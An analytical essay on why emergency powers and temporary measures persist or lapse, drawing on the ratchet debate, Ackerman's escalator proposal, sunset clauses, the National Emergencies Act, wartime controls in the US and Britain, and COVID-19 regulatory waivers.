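In his review of *Terror in the Balance*, Lawson could see no answer to the book's main argument, and he discussed the ratchet in only one sentence. He disagreed with Vermeule and Posner about legal interpretation. Lawson thought the original meaning of the Constitution supported judicial deference in emergencies. In *Originalism and Emergencies*, Vermeule and Posner (2007) doubted that people who interpret the Constitution differently could agree on this.

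The law professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin gave the book a much less friendly review in *Terror Conflated?* (2008). She objects that it tells an American success story and ignores what other countries have been through. She says that research on emergency powers consistently finds that they are "rarely, if ever" short-lived. She also thinks the book ignores how emergency rules spill over into normal law, which she and the legal scholar Oren Gross had discussed in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006). In her account, the normal and exceptional systems influence each other, which makes the emergency very hard to undo. One of her examples is the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which Britain exported to its colonies and which, she says, helped shape modern executive power and cabinet government.

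Spillover is a serious answer to critics who ask what mechanism would drive a ratchet. A police force that may hold terrorism suspects for a week without charge might organise its interviews and training around that week, find the arrangement convenient, and ask for the same power in gang cases. If the legislature agrees and later repeals the terrorism law, the gang law remains. A researcher who followed only the terrorism law would record that it had ended.

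But "rarely, if ever" is too strong, given the American riot acts that expired on schedule and the many economic controls that governments dismantled after the world wars. Ni Aolain also praises the robustness of American judges after 2001, citing Supreme Court decisions of 2004 and 2006. She means this as evidence against judicial deference, and it is, but judges pushing back within five years is also what we would expect if the constitution recovers after an emergency.

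Hertie School's *Democracy on the tightrope* argues that nuclear weapons, the Cold War and terrorism cumulatively led to more and more delegation to the US executive over 70 years, and that Congress, despite trying to restore its oversight after Vietnam, has mostly deferred to the president since. But if missiles can arrive in half an hour, no legislature can meet in time to decide on a response, so nuclear weapons would have given the president more power even if nobody had ever declared an emergency. The history is therefore compatible with both theories, unless someone can work out how much of the delegation came from technology alone.

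### Which objections survive

Posner and Vermeule's complaint that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism looks like their weakest, and their reply to Tushnet undermines it further. In that reply, they describe normal politics as stuck in a "sclerotic status quo" that an emergency can break open. If that is right, politics should get stuck again once the emergency ends, this time with the new rule in place. The difficulty of repealing a law without an end date would then be the missing mechanism. It would protect emancipation as well as a detention power, so it explains why policies last without implying that liberty must decline. Several of the reforms they favour most would count as ratchets in the basic sense of the term.

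The objection that the concept is unclear is strong against the claim that liberty falls with every emergency. It is weaker against Higgs, who specified his baseline for comparison and proposed several reasons why government might stay larger. Whether people adapt to lost liberties is still an open question. The argument that a lasting change may be an improvement also holds, but it requires critics to show that a measure does harm and officials who keep it to show what they learned.

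If no general ratchet exists, we should expect persistence to vary a lot from case to case. Measures that prove useful would stay, and others would end unless somebody with enough influence wanted to keep them. Douglas finds roughly this pattern in a book comparing different countries' counter-terrorism laws. He reports that emergencies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such laws, that the laws may outlast the fears behind them, and that governments' responses depend on institutional interests and prior beliefs. But usefulness and politics can together explain almost any outcome after the event, so the prediction can be tested only if someone says beforehand which measures are useful and who will fight for them.

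The debate was about civil liberties, especially detention, searches and surveillance, and hardly touched on safety rules. Vermeule comes closest in a footnote on a study by the economist Matthew Kahn, who found that individual legislators were less likely to support bills tied to prominent environmental disasters, partly because the bills were apparently extreme. The sceptics' view implies that a suspended safety rule would return unless experience showed that the rule had done little good, or the firms that save money had more influence than the people who bear the risk.

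## The view that the terms of a measure decide whether it ends

In 1717 Maryland's colonial legislature passed a temporary law on quitrents, the yearly payments that landholders owed to the colony's proprietor. The legislature kept renewing it until 1733, when the lower house refused and the law ended. If the law had been permanent, the lower house could not have ended it alone. The case, which Gersen mentions in a footnote, illustrates a third explanation for why some measures end and others stay. On this institutional view, a measure's survival depends most on who has to act to keep it in force, by what date, and with how large a majority. Higgs instead emphasises what people come to want and believe during a crisis, and his critics emphasise whether a measure turned out to be useful.

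This view predicts that two equally popular and useful measures will have different outcomes if one needs a vote to continue and the other needs a vote to stop. Pairs that differ only in this way are hard to find, because legislators choose which laws get an end date and tend to choose the ones that worry them.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The most ambitious design of this kind comes from Ackerman, who feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack produces a repressive law, the law fails to prevent the next attack, and that attack produces a harsher law. He didn't want to forbid emergency powers, because he thought no democratic government could keep popular support after an attack without visibly acting to calm people. So he looked for powers that a government could have immediately but would find hard to keep.

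Ackerman drew partly on the Roman dictatorship. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls appoint a dictator, but neither consul could appoint himself, and the dictator served for at most six months with no renewal. By his count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit. He thought a modern country would be foolish to replace its president or prime minister during a crisis, so he put the check in the legislature instead. The table applies his percentages to a chamber of 100 members, all of them voting.

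| Stage | Length | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, otherwise two at most | None | None |
| First approval | Two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Second approval | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Third approval | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later approval | Two months | 80 | 21 |

An emergency would reach the 80 per cent stage between six and eight months after it began. Ackerman doubts that any modern legislature could sustain that majority for long unless the attacks continued. He also expects the rule to make presidents use their powers carefully much earlier, because they will soon need the opposition's votes. The rule also gives legislators who are afraid to vote no in the first week a politically safer way to oppose the emergency later. They can vote yes twice, thank the president for getting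 the situation under control, and then vote no.

Ackerman suggests that enough legislators would vote against extending an emergency to block it. He cites a scorecard that the American Civil Liberties Union kept on the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. On its fifteen test issues, 115 members of the House sided with the union 80 per cent of the time, and 88 votes would be enough to block an 80 per cent majority there. His proposal would also prevent a government from letting an emergency expire and declaring a new one the next morning with a bare majority, because the threshold for a new emergency would fall only gradually, on the same two-month schedule.

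Ackerman recognized that his scheme, by making a president depend on opposition votes, would also give the president more reason to hide whatever would lose them, such as the arrest of innocent people. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document and a duty to report before each vote. After the emergency, another opposition-led committee would investigate how the government had used its powers and publish its findings within a year.

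He accepted that the United States would never adopt all this as a constitutional amendment and suggested putting much of it in an ordinary statute, which would make it much weaker. If a president and a majority in both chambers wanted to continue an emergency but couldn't reach 70 per cent, they could pass a bill lowering the threshold to 51. They would have to do it openly, which might embarrass some of them, but that is a much smaller obstacle than the 70 per cent vote in the table.

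### Would a legislature adopt such a rule?

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his prescription. Ackerman attributes lasting restrictions on liberty to panic and the politicians who exploit it, but those same politicians would have to enact the escalator. Politicians as short-sighted as he claims wouldn't pass it, and politicians with enough self-restraint to pass it would hardly need it, because they could simply let emergency powers expire.

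In *Inside or Outside the System?*, Posner and Vermeule later found the same pattern in much other writing on public law. A scholar explains a problem by assuming that officials are ambitious or partisan, then asks the same officials to solve it in the public interest. Economists call a related idea the determinacy paradox. A theory that can predict what officials do should also predict how they will respond to the theorist's advice. If officials care only about their own interests, they will take only advice about those interests.

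This is a good objection to careless proposals, but Posner and Vermeule themselves say that it concerns only consistency, and that some consistent set of assumptions can usually support almost any argument. One isn't hard to find here, because legislators in a quiet year don't know who will be president in the next crisis, so members of both parties have a selfish reason to limit that president's powers. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when it was not responding to an attack. The expiry dates in the Patriot Act are harder for Vermeule to explain, because House Republicans insisted on them within weeks of September 11, when legislators' fear was at its height.

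Those expiry dates were a much milder restraint than the escalator, because a simple majority and the president could remove them, and mostly did. Congress has passed many end dates but has never adopted anything like Ackerman's rising majorities, so on that narrower point Vermeule's pessimism looks right so far.

### What an expiry date is worth

Gersen considers a more modest device, the ordinary sunset clause. He separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. A permanent law is hard to pass but fairly easy to defend, because blocking a repeal is easier than passing a bill. A temporary law is usually easier to pass the first time. Opponents have little reason to seek its repeal in its second year if it will end in its third, but its supporters must then pass it again to keep it. He finds no general reason to think that either kind takes more effort in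 total. An expiry date shifts much of the effort to a later legislature, which may have other priorities.

The date also changes what a law is worth to a lobby. Gersen writes v for the yearly benefit and δ for the discount factor, the value today of one dollar next year. A permanent law that nobody ever repeals is worth

v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law saves an industry $10 million a year and that δ is 0.9. The permanent law is worth $100 million. A three-year law is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1, or about $27 million, if it really ends. But if the industry expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time the law runs out, the three-year law is worth about $79 million. An end date changes the industry's calculations only a little if the industry expects Congress to extend it. Gersen makes a similar point about very long terms. If the end date is ten years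 away, the people affected should at first behave as though the law were permanent.

His main argument for temporary laws is that they suit dangers that nobody understands yet. Legislators know more at the second vote than at the first, and the fear caused by a vivid event has had time to fade. Lobbyists who misled a committee have to face it again. He compares this to venture capital, where investors often release money in stages so they can stop if the company does badly.

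Kysar (2011) disagrees in *Lasting Legislation*, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Experience in the American states gives her view some support. From 1976 onwards, about half of them enacted laws under which regulatory agencies would be terminated if they failed a periodic review. The reviews took a lot of work, and Gersen quotes a judgement that they abolished only trivial regulations, which the states would probably have dropped anyway. The threat of termination had little effect where an agency's defenders turned up for the review.

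*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and concludes that it also depends on the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. For example, if a temporary law cuts inspections at a chemical plant from twelve a year to two, the twelve inspections return when it expires. If the president and both chambers consider twelve excessive, they will agree on a new law, perhaps with two inspections and perhaps with five. If one chamber is content with twelve, it can keep that number by declining to pass a new law.

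### The National Emergencies Act

Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to powers that Congress has written into many other statutes. *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, an advocacy piece by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, cites a count of 137 such powers. The yearly renewal deadline does little to limit a declaration, because the president, who uses the powers, can renew it with a signature. The oldest emergency still running is the one over Iran from 1979, and the title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* suggests how many have accumulated.

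The 1976 act originally had a second, much stronger check. Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court decided INS v. Chadha, a deportation case in which the House had overruled the executive by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can't change people's legal position this way, but must pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president. Weitzman's *Back to Good* explains that many people assumed the same reasoning applied to the emergencies law, so in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

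Before the change, 51 senators and 218 representatives could end an emergency. Now, if the president objects, it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if the rest of Congress wants to end it. In Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could end it after eight months.

The border emergency of 2019 shows how much the terms of a measure matter. Congress had repeatedly refused to pay for President Trump's wall on the Mexican border. He declared an emergency, which let him use money from the military construction budget, and told reporters "I didn't need to do this" but that he wanted the wall faster. The House voted to end the emergency in February 2019 and the Senate did the same in March. Both chambers passed a second resolution to end it in September. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and neither chamber had the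 two-thirds majority needed to override him. According to Weitzman, he took $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects that year and another $7.2 billion from the Pentagon in 2020. The emergency ended in January 2021, on Joe Biden's first day as president.

Under the original procedure, the Senate's vote in March 2019 would have ended the emergency 22 months earlier. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, because the votes are known and only the rule is different. However, a few senators may have voted against the emergency only because they knew a veto would follow. Still, the president could veto Congress's decision because of an amendment made in 1985. Public fear had little to do with it, since polls in the weeks after the declaration found that most Americans opposed the emergency.

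Weitzman would like to bring back the concurrent resolution, on a narrower reading of Chadha that allows Congress to reverse a political decision like declaring an emergency. He concedes that the Supreme Court would probably disagree. A law can avoid the problem by ending each emergency automatically unless Congress votes to continue it, because Congress then doesn't have to overrule the president.

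### Why one part of the Patriot Act lapsed

Congress let the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, but made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent in March 2006. Both laws were controversial, and Republicans controlled Congress on both occasions. Gersen notes that bills to make the weapons ban permanent had failed. Supporters of a law with a sunset clause must win another vote to keep it, and we can't predict from the clause whether they will.

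Section 215, one of the provisions that kept an end date in 2006, let investigators obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Congress extended it more than once while the public did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013. In 2015 Congress renewed the section but banned the bulk collection. The section expired in March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its own amended version until May. President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. A narrower pre-2001 power over business records came back into force, and investigators could keep using the wider one in cases they had already opened.

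Each chamber of Congress voted for some form of Section 215 in 2020, but it never came back because they disagreed about the details. Once a law reaches its end date, such a disagreement has the same effect as a defeat. The provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006 needed no vote in 2020, so a disagreement over one of them would have left it in force unchanged.

The end date only partly explains this outcome. Congress had kept it on Section 215 partly because the section made members uneasy, and Snowden's disclosures increased their unease. A less controversial provision with the same end date might well have been renewed. The disclosures also suggest that Ackerman was right to worry about information. The early renewals did little to restrain a practice that most of the legislators voting, and nearly all of their constituents, couldn't discuss.

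### A popular law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful test of this view because it has so much support, though it isn't an emergency measure. It protects companies from lawsuits and some privacy claims when they share data about cyber threats with the government and each other. Federal News Network reported in 2026 that the act had lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September.

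Industry groups and members of both parties wanted a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law, and no majority had decided to end it. But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, held up the renewal because he wanted changes to protect free speech. Congress then extended the law once more through a stopgap bill that funded the whole government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the bill kept the protections in place until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries were asking for an extension through 2035.

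James Madison raised a similar worry in 1789, when Thomas Jefferson suggested to him that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that the period around each expiry would bring instability and factional struggle. Gersen thinks Madison exaggerated, and he probably did for many laws. But a company that finds a flaw in a water plant's software has to decide whether to report it without knowing whether it will have legal protection next month. The trade associations warned that a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing such flaws depended on the law providing that protection.

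The renewals didn't produce much deliberation either. Hamilton hoped that recurring deadlines would force legislators to take a public position, but a member who votes for a stopgap bill is mainly voting to keep the government open and may have no view on sharing cyber threat data. Congress has also kept renewing the Defense Production Act and the Price-Anderson limits on nuclear liability for decades, so we can't judge how carefully anyone looked at a law by whether it lapsed or was renewed.

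### How to write a measure that ends

The American cases support some fairly specific advice on drafting:

- Somebody other than the official who uses the power should have to approve its continuation. The yearly deadline for national emergencies has failed mainly because the president can meet it alone.
- The measure should end by itself if that approval doesn't come. After Chadha, a right to vote it down later is worth little against a president with a veto.
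- Each renewal should carry a new end date. A single vote in 2006 took most of the Patriot Act's provisions out of reach of the kind of dispute that prevented the renewal of Section 215.
- The people who vote should know how officials have used the measure, including what is secret.
- The vote should come some weeks before the deadline, on the measure alone, and no committee chair should be able to prevent it. This wouldn't save a law that has lost its majority, but it would have saved the cyber law from lapsing when hardly anyone wanted it to.

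Ackerman's rising majorities aren't on the list because no American case has tested them. They would also make the last problem worse, since a small minority could end a measure that nearly everyone still needed. He accepted that risk for detention without trial, where ending too late can mean months in prison for innocent people. The case for a high threshold is similar for a safety exemption if an accident would be catastrophic, but weaker if the exemption keeps hospitals supplied.

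Most waivers have few of these features. A regulator can often extend a ninety-day suspension of factory inspections by another ninety days by publishing a notice, and those who want the inspections back must then persuade the same regulator that the first notice was a mistake. Under the advice above, the original waiver would name an outside body that must agree to any extension, and would require the regulator to tell that body what had happened in the uninspected factories.

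## Which wartime controls ended and which stayed

Governments dismantled most of the large economic controls of the two world wars, some within days of the end of the fighting and others only after nine years. A few lasted for decades. These well-known cases aren't enough to estimate what share of all wartime measures ended, but they show how some measures came to end while others from the same war stayed.

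### The United States after 1918 and 1945

The War Industries Board, which had allocated materials and negotiated prices for American industry, closed on 1 January 1919, seven weeks after the armistice. Its chairman, the financier Bernard Baruch, wanted to close it, and President Wilson agreed. But steel producers feared a slump and wanted the government to keep approving agreed prices. A new board in the Commerce Department tried to continue the practice, but the government's own railway administration refused to pay the approved price for steel, and the scheme collapsed within months.

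The federal government had run the railways since December 1917. A year later William McAdoo, the official in charge, asked Congress to extend federal operation for five years, and the rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. The owners wanted their lines back, and Congress passed a law that returned them on 1 March 1920. The law also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, more power over rates than it had before the war. Federal operation ended, but some of the increase in federal control remained, as Higgs would expect.

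US petrol rationing ended on 15 August 1945, the day after President Truman announced Japan's surrender. Meat and butter rationing ended in November, but sugar was still scarce and stayed rationed until June 1947. The War Production Board, which had directed industrial output, closed in November 1945 after lifting most of its orders, and a smaller agency took over the rest.

Price control lasted a year longer because people disagreed about whether the need for it had passed. The National Association of Manufacturers campaigned for its removal, while unions and consumer groups wanted to keep it until supplies recovered. The law was due to expire on 30 June 1946. Truman vetoed a weak extension, the controls lapsed, prices jumped, and Congress passed another weak version in late July. Cattle producers then held back their animals until butchers' shops were empty. Truman lifted controls on meat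 in October and on nearly everything else except rents, sugar and rice on 9 November, days after his party had lost both houses of Congress. Because the law had an expiry date, opponents of price control only had to resist its renewal. Congress authorised price and wage controls again in 1950, for the Korean War.

### Britain's slower exit

During the First World War, the Munitions of War Acts banned strikes in war industries and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. Parliament repealed the strike ban on 21 November 1918, ten days after the armistice. The Ministry of Labour's *Conciliation and Arbitration* (1921), its official report for 1919, explains that organised employers and workers opposed compulsion in peacetime. A temporary law kept wages from falling below their armistice rates for six months. Parliament extended it twice, to September 1920, with the agreement of both sides.

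Arbitration survived in a voluntary form. The Industrial Courts Act of 1919 set up a permanent court that could normally hear a dispute only if both sides consented. The government dealt with 99 disputes in 1913 and settled 1,323 in 1919. Unions and employers had apparently got used to arbitration during the war and kept using it when they no longer had to.

The Ministry's report also covers a much less conspicuous measure, the Coal Mines (Minimum Wage) Act, which Parliament passed in 1912 to end a national strike. The act was to last only three years, but Parliament kept renewing it through a general law for expiring statutes. Apparently nobody objected enough to stop it, although few of the boards that set the minimum rates had any reason to meet in 1919.

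Identity cards lasted much longer than the strike ban. Parliament introduced them in September 1939 under a law that would run until the government formally declared the emergency over, which no government did in 1945. In December 1950 a constable named Harold Muckle stopped a motorist, Harry Willcock, in north London and asked for his card. Willcock refused to show it and argued in court that the law had lapsed when the emergency ended. In Willcock v Muckle (1951) the High Court upheld his conviction because the law was still in force. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding the cards from motorists under a law passed for wartime security. Willcock's supporters campaigned against the cards, and a new Conservative government abolished them in February 1952.

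Food rationing in Britain ended on 4 July 1954, when the government stopped rationing meat and bacon. Britain had extended rationing after the war by including bread from 1946 to 1948. The country was short of dollars to pay for imported food, and the Labour government defended rationing as a way to share the available food fairly. The British Housewives' League protested against it, and the Conservatives made it an election issue. They won office in October 1951 but took almost three years to end it. A control that outlasts a war because the shortage continues is weak evidence of a ratchet.

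### Rents and pub hours

Congress authorised rent control in 1942 as part of wartime price regulation, and federal officials froze New York City's rents in 1943. After the war Congress gradually loosened the controls and let states and cities drop them, which most cities had done by the mid-1950s. New York State instead took over the programme in 1950 and gave New York City responsibility for its own rent controls in 1962.

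Most New York households rent, so tenants there had more votes than in cities of homeowners. Tenants with controlled rents knew how much more they would pay if the controls ended. Much of the harm from keeping the controls fell on people who couldn't find a flat, many of whom couldn't vote in the city because they didn't yet live there. The law also depends on a housing emergency, which the city can declare while fewer than 5 per cent of rental homes are vacant, and the city has renewed the declaration regularly for decades. The original programme now covers only a small number of long-standing tenants and their successors. Rent stabilisation, a broader system that began in 1969, covers about a million flats. New York does have a housing shortage, though critics would say that rent control helps to prolong it.

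Before the First World War, a London pub could open at five in the morning and close at half past midnight. In 1915 the government set up a Central Control Board to stop drinking from slowing munitions work. In the areas under its control, which came to include most of the population, the board cut opening hours to about five and a half a day and required an afternoon break. Parliament abolished the board in 1921 but made a milder version of its limits permanent, allowing eight hours a day in most places and nine in London. English and Welsh pubs couldn't stay open through the afternoon on weekdays again until 1988.

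Convictions for drunkenness in England and Wales fell by more than four fifths between 1913 and 1918. That gave temperance campaigners a strong argument, although beer had also become weaker and more expensive, and millions of young men were away. Many brewers and publicans could accept shorter hours, which they preferred to prohibition or state ownership. This looks partly like the learning that Posner and Vermeule describe. The restriction also lasted, even though the public encountered it every day, because the businesses best placed to oppose it had mostly stopped doing so.

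### A written promise to restore

All these measures restricted what people or firms could do. Britain also suspended many workplace protections during the First World War, and then restored them. Most were union customs rather than public safety rules, and many protected skilled men's jobs and pay more than anyone's health. But restoring them posed much the same problem as ending a safety exemption, because thousands of workplaces had reorganised to operate without them.

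By early 1915 the army needed far more shells than the factories could make. In the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*, Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, later listed the customs that stood in the way, including limits on overtime, night duty and Sunday work, on how much a machine was expected to produce, and on who could operate it. Ministers met the unions at the Treasury on 17 March 1915. The miners walked out on the first day, according to a history published by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers signed only after it obtained separate assurances that the customs would be suspended only at firms on war work and that the government would limit those firms' excess profits.

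Under the resulting Treasury Agreements, the unions gave up strikes and relaxed their rules on conditions that the Ministry of Labour later set out:

- Any departure from pre-war practice would last only for the war and apply only to war work.
- It would not weaken the union's claim to have the practice back afterwards.
- Someone would keep a record of each departure.
- If a factory brought in new inventions, pre-war practice on similar work would determine who got the jobs after the war.
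- The government would use its influence to restore the old conditions in every case.

The voluntary arrangement didn't last long. By June 1915 there were 48,000 fewer engineering workers than before the war, according to 1914-1918-online's *Labour, Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Great Britain and Ireland)*, and Parliament passed the first Munitions of War Act that summer. The same section of the act suspended restrictive practices in "controlled establishments", munitions firms under special government supervision, and treated every owner of such a firm as having promised to restore the practices.

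Employers had to record each change. The Ministry eventually held over 30,000 records from more than 5,000 establishments, and Horne told the Commons that three quarters of them concerned women working on machines that only men had used before. He admitted the records were incomplete. Even so, in 1919 a union could often produce a document showing what the custom had been, who had changed it and when. Without one, an employer could have argued that the custom had never existed or had already been dying out.

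### How the 1919 Act worked

Ministers repeated the promise two days after the armistice, but it didn't become law for another nine months. The government's first draft required an employer to restore a practice only if a majority of the workers affected demanded it, and a committee of employers and union leaders couldn't agree on it. The Ministry prepared another bill, then withdrew it so that the two sides could try again. J. R. Clynes, a Labour member who had been at the Treasury conference in 1915, complained that the delay had caused a lot of suspicion.

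The version they agreed was much stronger. The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act became law on 15 August 1919. It gave employers two months to restore the old practices, whether or not any worker asked, and required them to maintain those practices for a year. Factories that had opened during the war had to adopt the customs of similar ones nearby. A union could take an employer to a munitions tribunal even if it had no members in the factory, and the fine could reach £25 for each day of delay. One member asked why the government was using a statute to restore customs that had never depended on one. Horne answered that the government had given a pledge and had no other way to make employers honour it. Clynes said more bluntly that the unions didn't trust the employers.

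The Act, reprinted in *Labour supply and regulation*, a 1923 book by H. Wolfe, let an employer depart from an old practice if the union that had maintained it agreed. If an employer had broken the Act because of a genuine and reasonable doubt about what it required, the tribunal could declare the correct interpretation without imposing a fine.

The Ministry of Labour reported that employers restored the practices in nearly every case where the workmen wanted them. More than a year after the Act took effect, there had been only 22 prosecutions. The complainants withdrew four of these, and four of the remaining 18 succeeded. The Ministry took the low number as proof that the Act had worked, but it had an interest in saying so, and prosecutions may also have been few because cases were hard to win.

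Some evidence supports the more pessimistic reading. Rubin's *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989), a study of the Act, draws on the Ministry's internal files. After a Scottish appeal judge ruled against a union, the Ministry's most senior official conceded that the decision "certainly is not in harmony with the promises" that had persuaded the unions to relax their rules. A union official told the tribunal that the men couldn't follow the legal subtleties and that it looked to them like a broken pledge. One engineering firm did lose, after an appeal, and paid £50.

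Many of the disputes were about whether the war had caused a change, because the Act covered only changes made "during and in consequence of" the war. Suppose a factory had bought a simpler machine in 1916 and had a woman operate it in place of a skilled man. The union would blame the war, while the employer could say that it would have bought the machine anyway. The tribunal then had to decide what would have happened in peacetime, which is also a problem for anyone trying to measure a ratchet.

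Even so, most employers complied, and the threat of a fine was probably not the main reason. Unions were unusually strong in 1919. About 2.6 million people were involved in stoppages that year, and more than 34 million working days were lost. G. D. H. Cole, who had advised the unions during the war, thought their long campaign had persuaded employers to take the "line of least resistance". Much of the work in dispute also disappeared when the army stopped ordering shells.

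The government kept its promise to the people it had given it to, whether or not the old rules deserved to return. Women bore much of the burden, since restoring the old customs often meant removing women from jobs they had done for years. Clynes reminded the Commons that hundreds of thousands of women and less skilled men had no part in the agreement, and that the war had left many homes dependent on a woman's wages. In one case a tribunal convicted an employer for giving skilled men's work to wounded ex-soldiers.

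Horne assured members that the bill would not bring back customs that held down output, though this is hard to reconcile with its text. In any case, restoration was compulsory for only a year. By 1921 a slump had weakened the unions, and in 1922 the engineering employers locked out their workers in a dispute over managers' control of the workshop, and won. Rubin sees the arguments over restoration as part of the background to that lockout. The unions still thought the method worth repeating, and Parliament considered another restoration bill in February 1942, during the Second World War.

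### American labour laws for women and minors

American states relaxed public labour laws during the Second World War, so their case is a closer match for a safety exemption. Many states limited working hours for women and minors, but employers in war factories wanted longer shifts. Employment of under-18s was growing "at a tremendous rate", according to the Children's Bureau's *Wartime Employment of Boys and Girls Under 18* (1943), and thousands had left school to work.

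Starting in 1941, New York Governor Herbert Lehman let the state's industrial commissioner suspend limits on long hours, night shifts and seven-day weeks. The New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee* describes how each manufacturer had to apply separately for an exemption, which lasted six months. The legislature did not approve this until January 1942, when it also validated the earlier decisions. In 1943 it extended the scheme from manufacturing to all essential civilian industries. Critics of emergency powers expect exemptions to grow in this way, although the six-month limit meant that employers had to keep reapplying.

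Several states protected minors more strictly than adults. The laws in New York and Louisiana allowed no exceptions for workers under 18, according to *1942 child labor* (2013), a blog's reprint of a survey of that year's legislation. Officials in a few other states let minors work longer than the statutory limit, up to 48 hours a week. One state lowered the minimum age for setting up pins in bowling alleys from 18 to 16.

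In Maine, a 1943 amendment published by the Maine Legislature kept the normal limit of nine hours a day for women in factories and workshops but allowed ten during the war, "ending on the declaration of peace". Because the nine-hour limit stayed in the permanent law, legislators would not have to pass it again.

State labour administrators who met in Chicago in October 1943 were already discussing how to maintain standards after the war (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943*, 1945). The federal Women's Bureau (1945) compiled the wartime changes state by state and told the Secretary of Labor that recording them was essential "for historic as well as present purposes".

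In February 1946 the bureau published a summary of each state's basic standards for women, leaving out the temporary wartime changes. This suggests that the bureau regarded the underlying laws as intact six months after Japan's surrender, but the summary is weaker evidence about what happened in the factories.

New York kept the old exemption as a standing option for use only during a defence emergency. The state's Defense Emergency Act of 1951 authorised the commissioner to grant similar dispensations to employers on defence work, and the New York State Senate's *Dispensing power* (1951) still carries the text. Most of the special limits on women's hours eventually disappeared for an unrelated reason. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment, courts and state governments concluded that laws restricting only women's hours were unlawful.

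### What the measures that ended had in common

Governments tended to be quickest to remove controls that people noticed every day and that an organised group opposed. A driver who handed over a petrol coupon knew that the government was restricting him and roughly why. American manufacturers, British housewives and the railways' owners all had an association or a party to press their case. Limits on pub hours were just as noticeable but lasted for most of the century, and drinkers mostly relied on a drink trade that had accepted the limits. In New York, landlords were organised against rent control, but tenants were organised too and had more votes.

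The same applies to suspended protections. British skilled workers got their customs back because they belonged to powerful unions, which had bargained for restoration before giving anything up. The women who lost their jobs had far less say. American women and minors in war factories had no comparable bargain and depended more on labour departments and on how legislators had drafted the exemptions.

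Controls were also more likely to end when everyone could see that the war was over, although the legal end of a war is often less clear than the end of the fighting. Willcock lost because nobody had formally ended the emergency of 1939. Maine's phrase "the declaration of peace" had a similar weakness. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, but the United States remained formally at war with Germany until 1951 and with Japan until 1952, so an employer who wanted the ten-hour day could have argued that peace had not yet been declared. The British Act of 1919 avoided this problem by tying restoration to its own passage, which gave employers until 15 October regardless of how the peace negotiations went.

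## Which COVID-19 waivers lapsed and which became permanent

In the spring of 2020, American regulators relaxed hundreds of rules within a few months, and at least one large department later listed its changes. This makes the pandemic the closest thing to a sample of waivers, since the wartime cases are mostly the ones historians happened to write about. Brookings' *Emergency Rulemaking in Response to COVID-19* reports that the White House budget office counted about 600 temporary actions across the federal government that cut rules or eased paperwork.

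### The list of 382

On 19 May 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13924, *Executive Order on Regulatory Relief to Support Economic Recovery*. It required agencies to identify rules that might hold back the economy and consider suspending or rescinding them. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Calls for Greater Regulatory Flexibility* (2020) explained that agencies also had to report which of their temporary pandemic policies should become permanent.

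The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded in November with a list of 382 actions, published in *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery; Request for Information (RFI)* (2020). It was still deciding which to keep, and said only that some changes would stay temporary and some would become permanent, perhaps with modifications. It gave the public about a month to comment.

The list gives only a rough total for calculating what share of waivers lapsed or became permanent. HHS warned that it was incomplete, and many entries have nothing to do with safety. One let the National Institutes of Health accept late grant applications. Another let clinics send patients home with up to 28 days of medication for opioid addiction, which could kill a child who found it. A count that gave these two equal weight would be a poor measure of safety exemptions.

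President Biden revoked Trump's order on 24 February 2021 with the White House's *Executive Order on the Revocation of Certain Presidential Actions* (2021). Agencies were no longer instructed to look for waivers worth keeping, though the waivers stayed in force. Nobody seems to have published a full count of what happened to the 382.

The best partial count comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency ended, it sorted 72 pandemic guidance documents by what would happen to them. According to BakerHostetler's *FDA Announces Impact of Ending COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, 22 would end with the emergency, 22 would end 180 days later, 24 would stay with revisions, and four would remain in effect. The FDA therefore planned to end 61 per cent and keep 39 per cent in some form.

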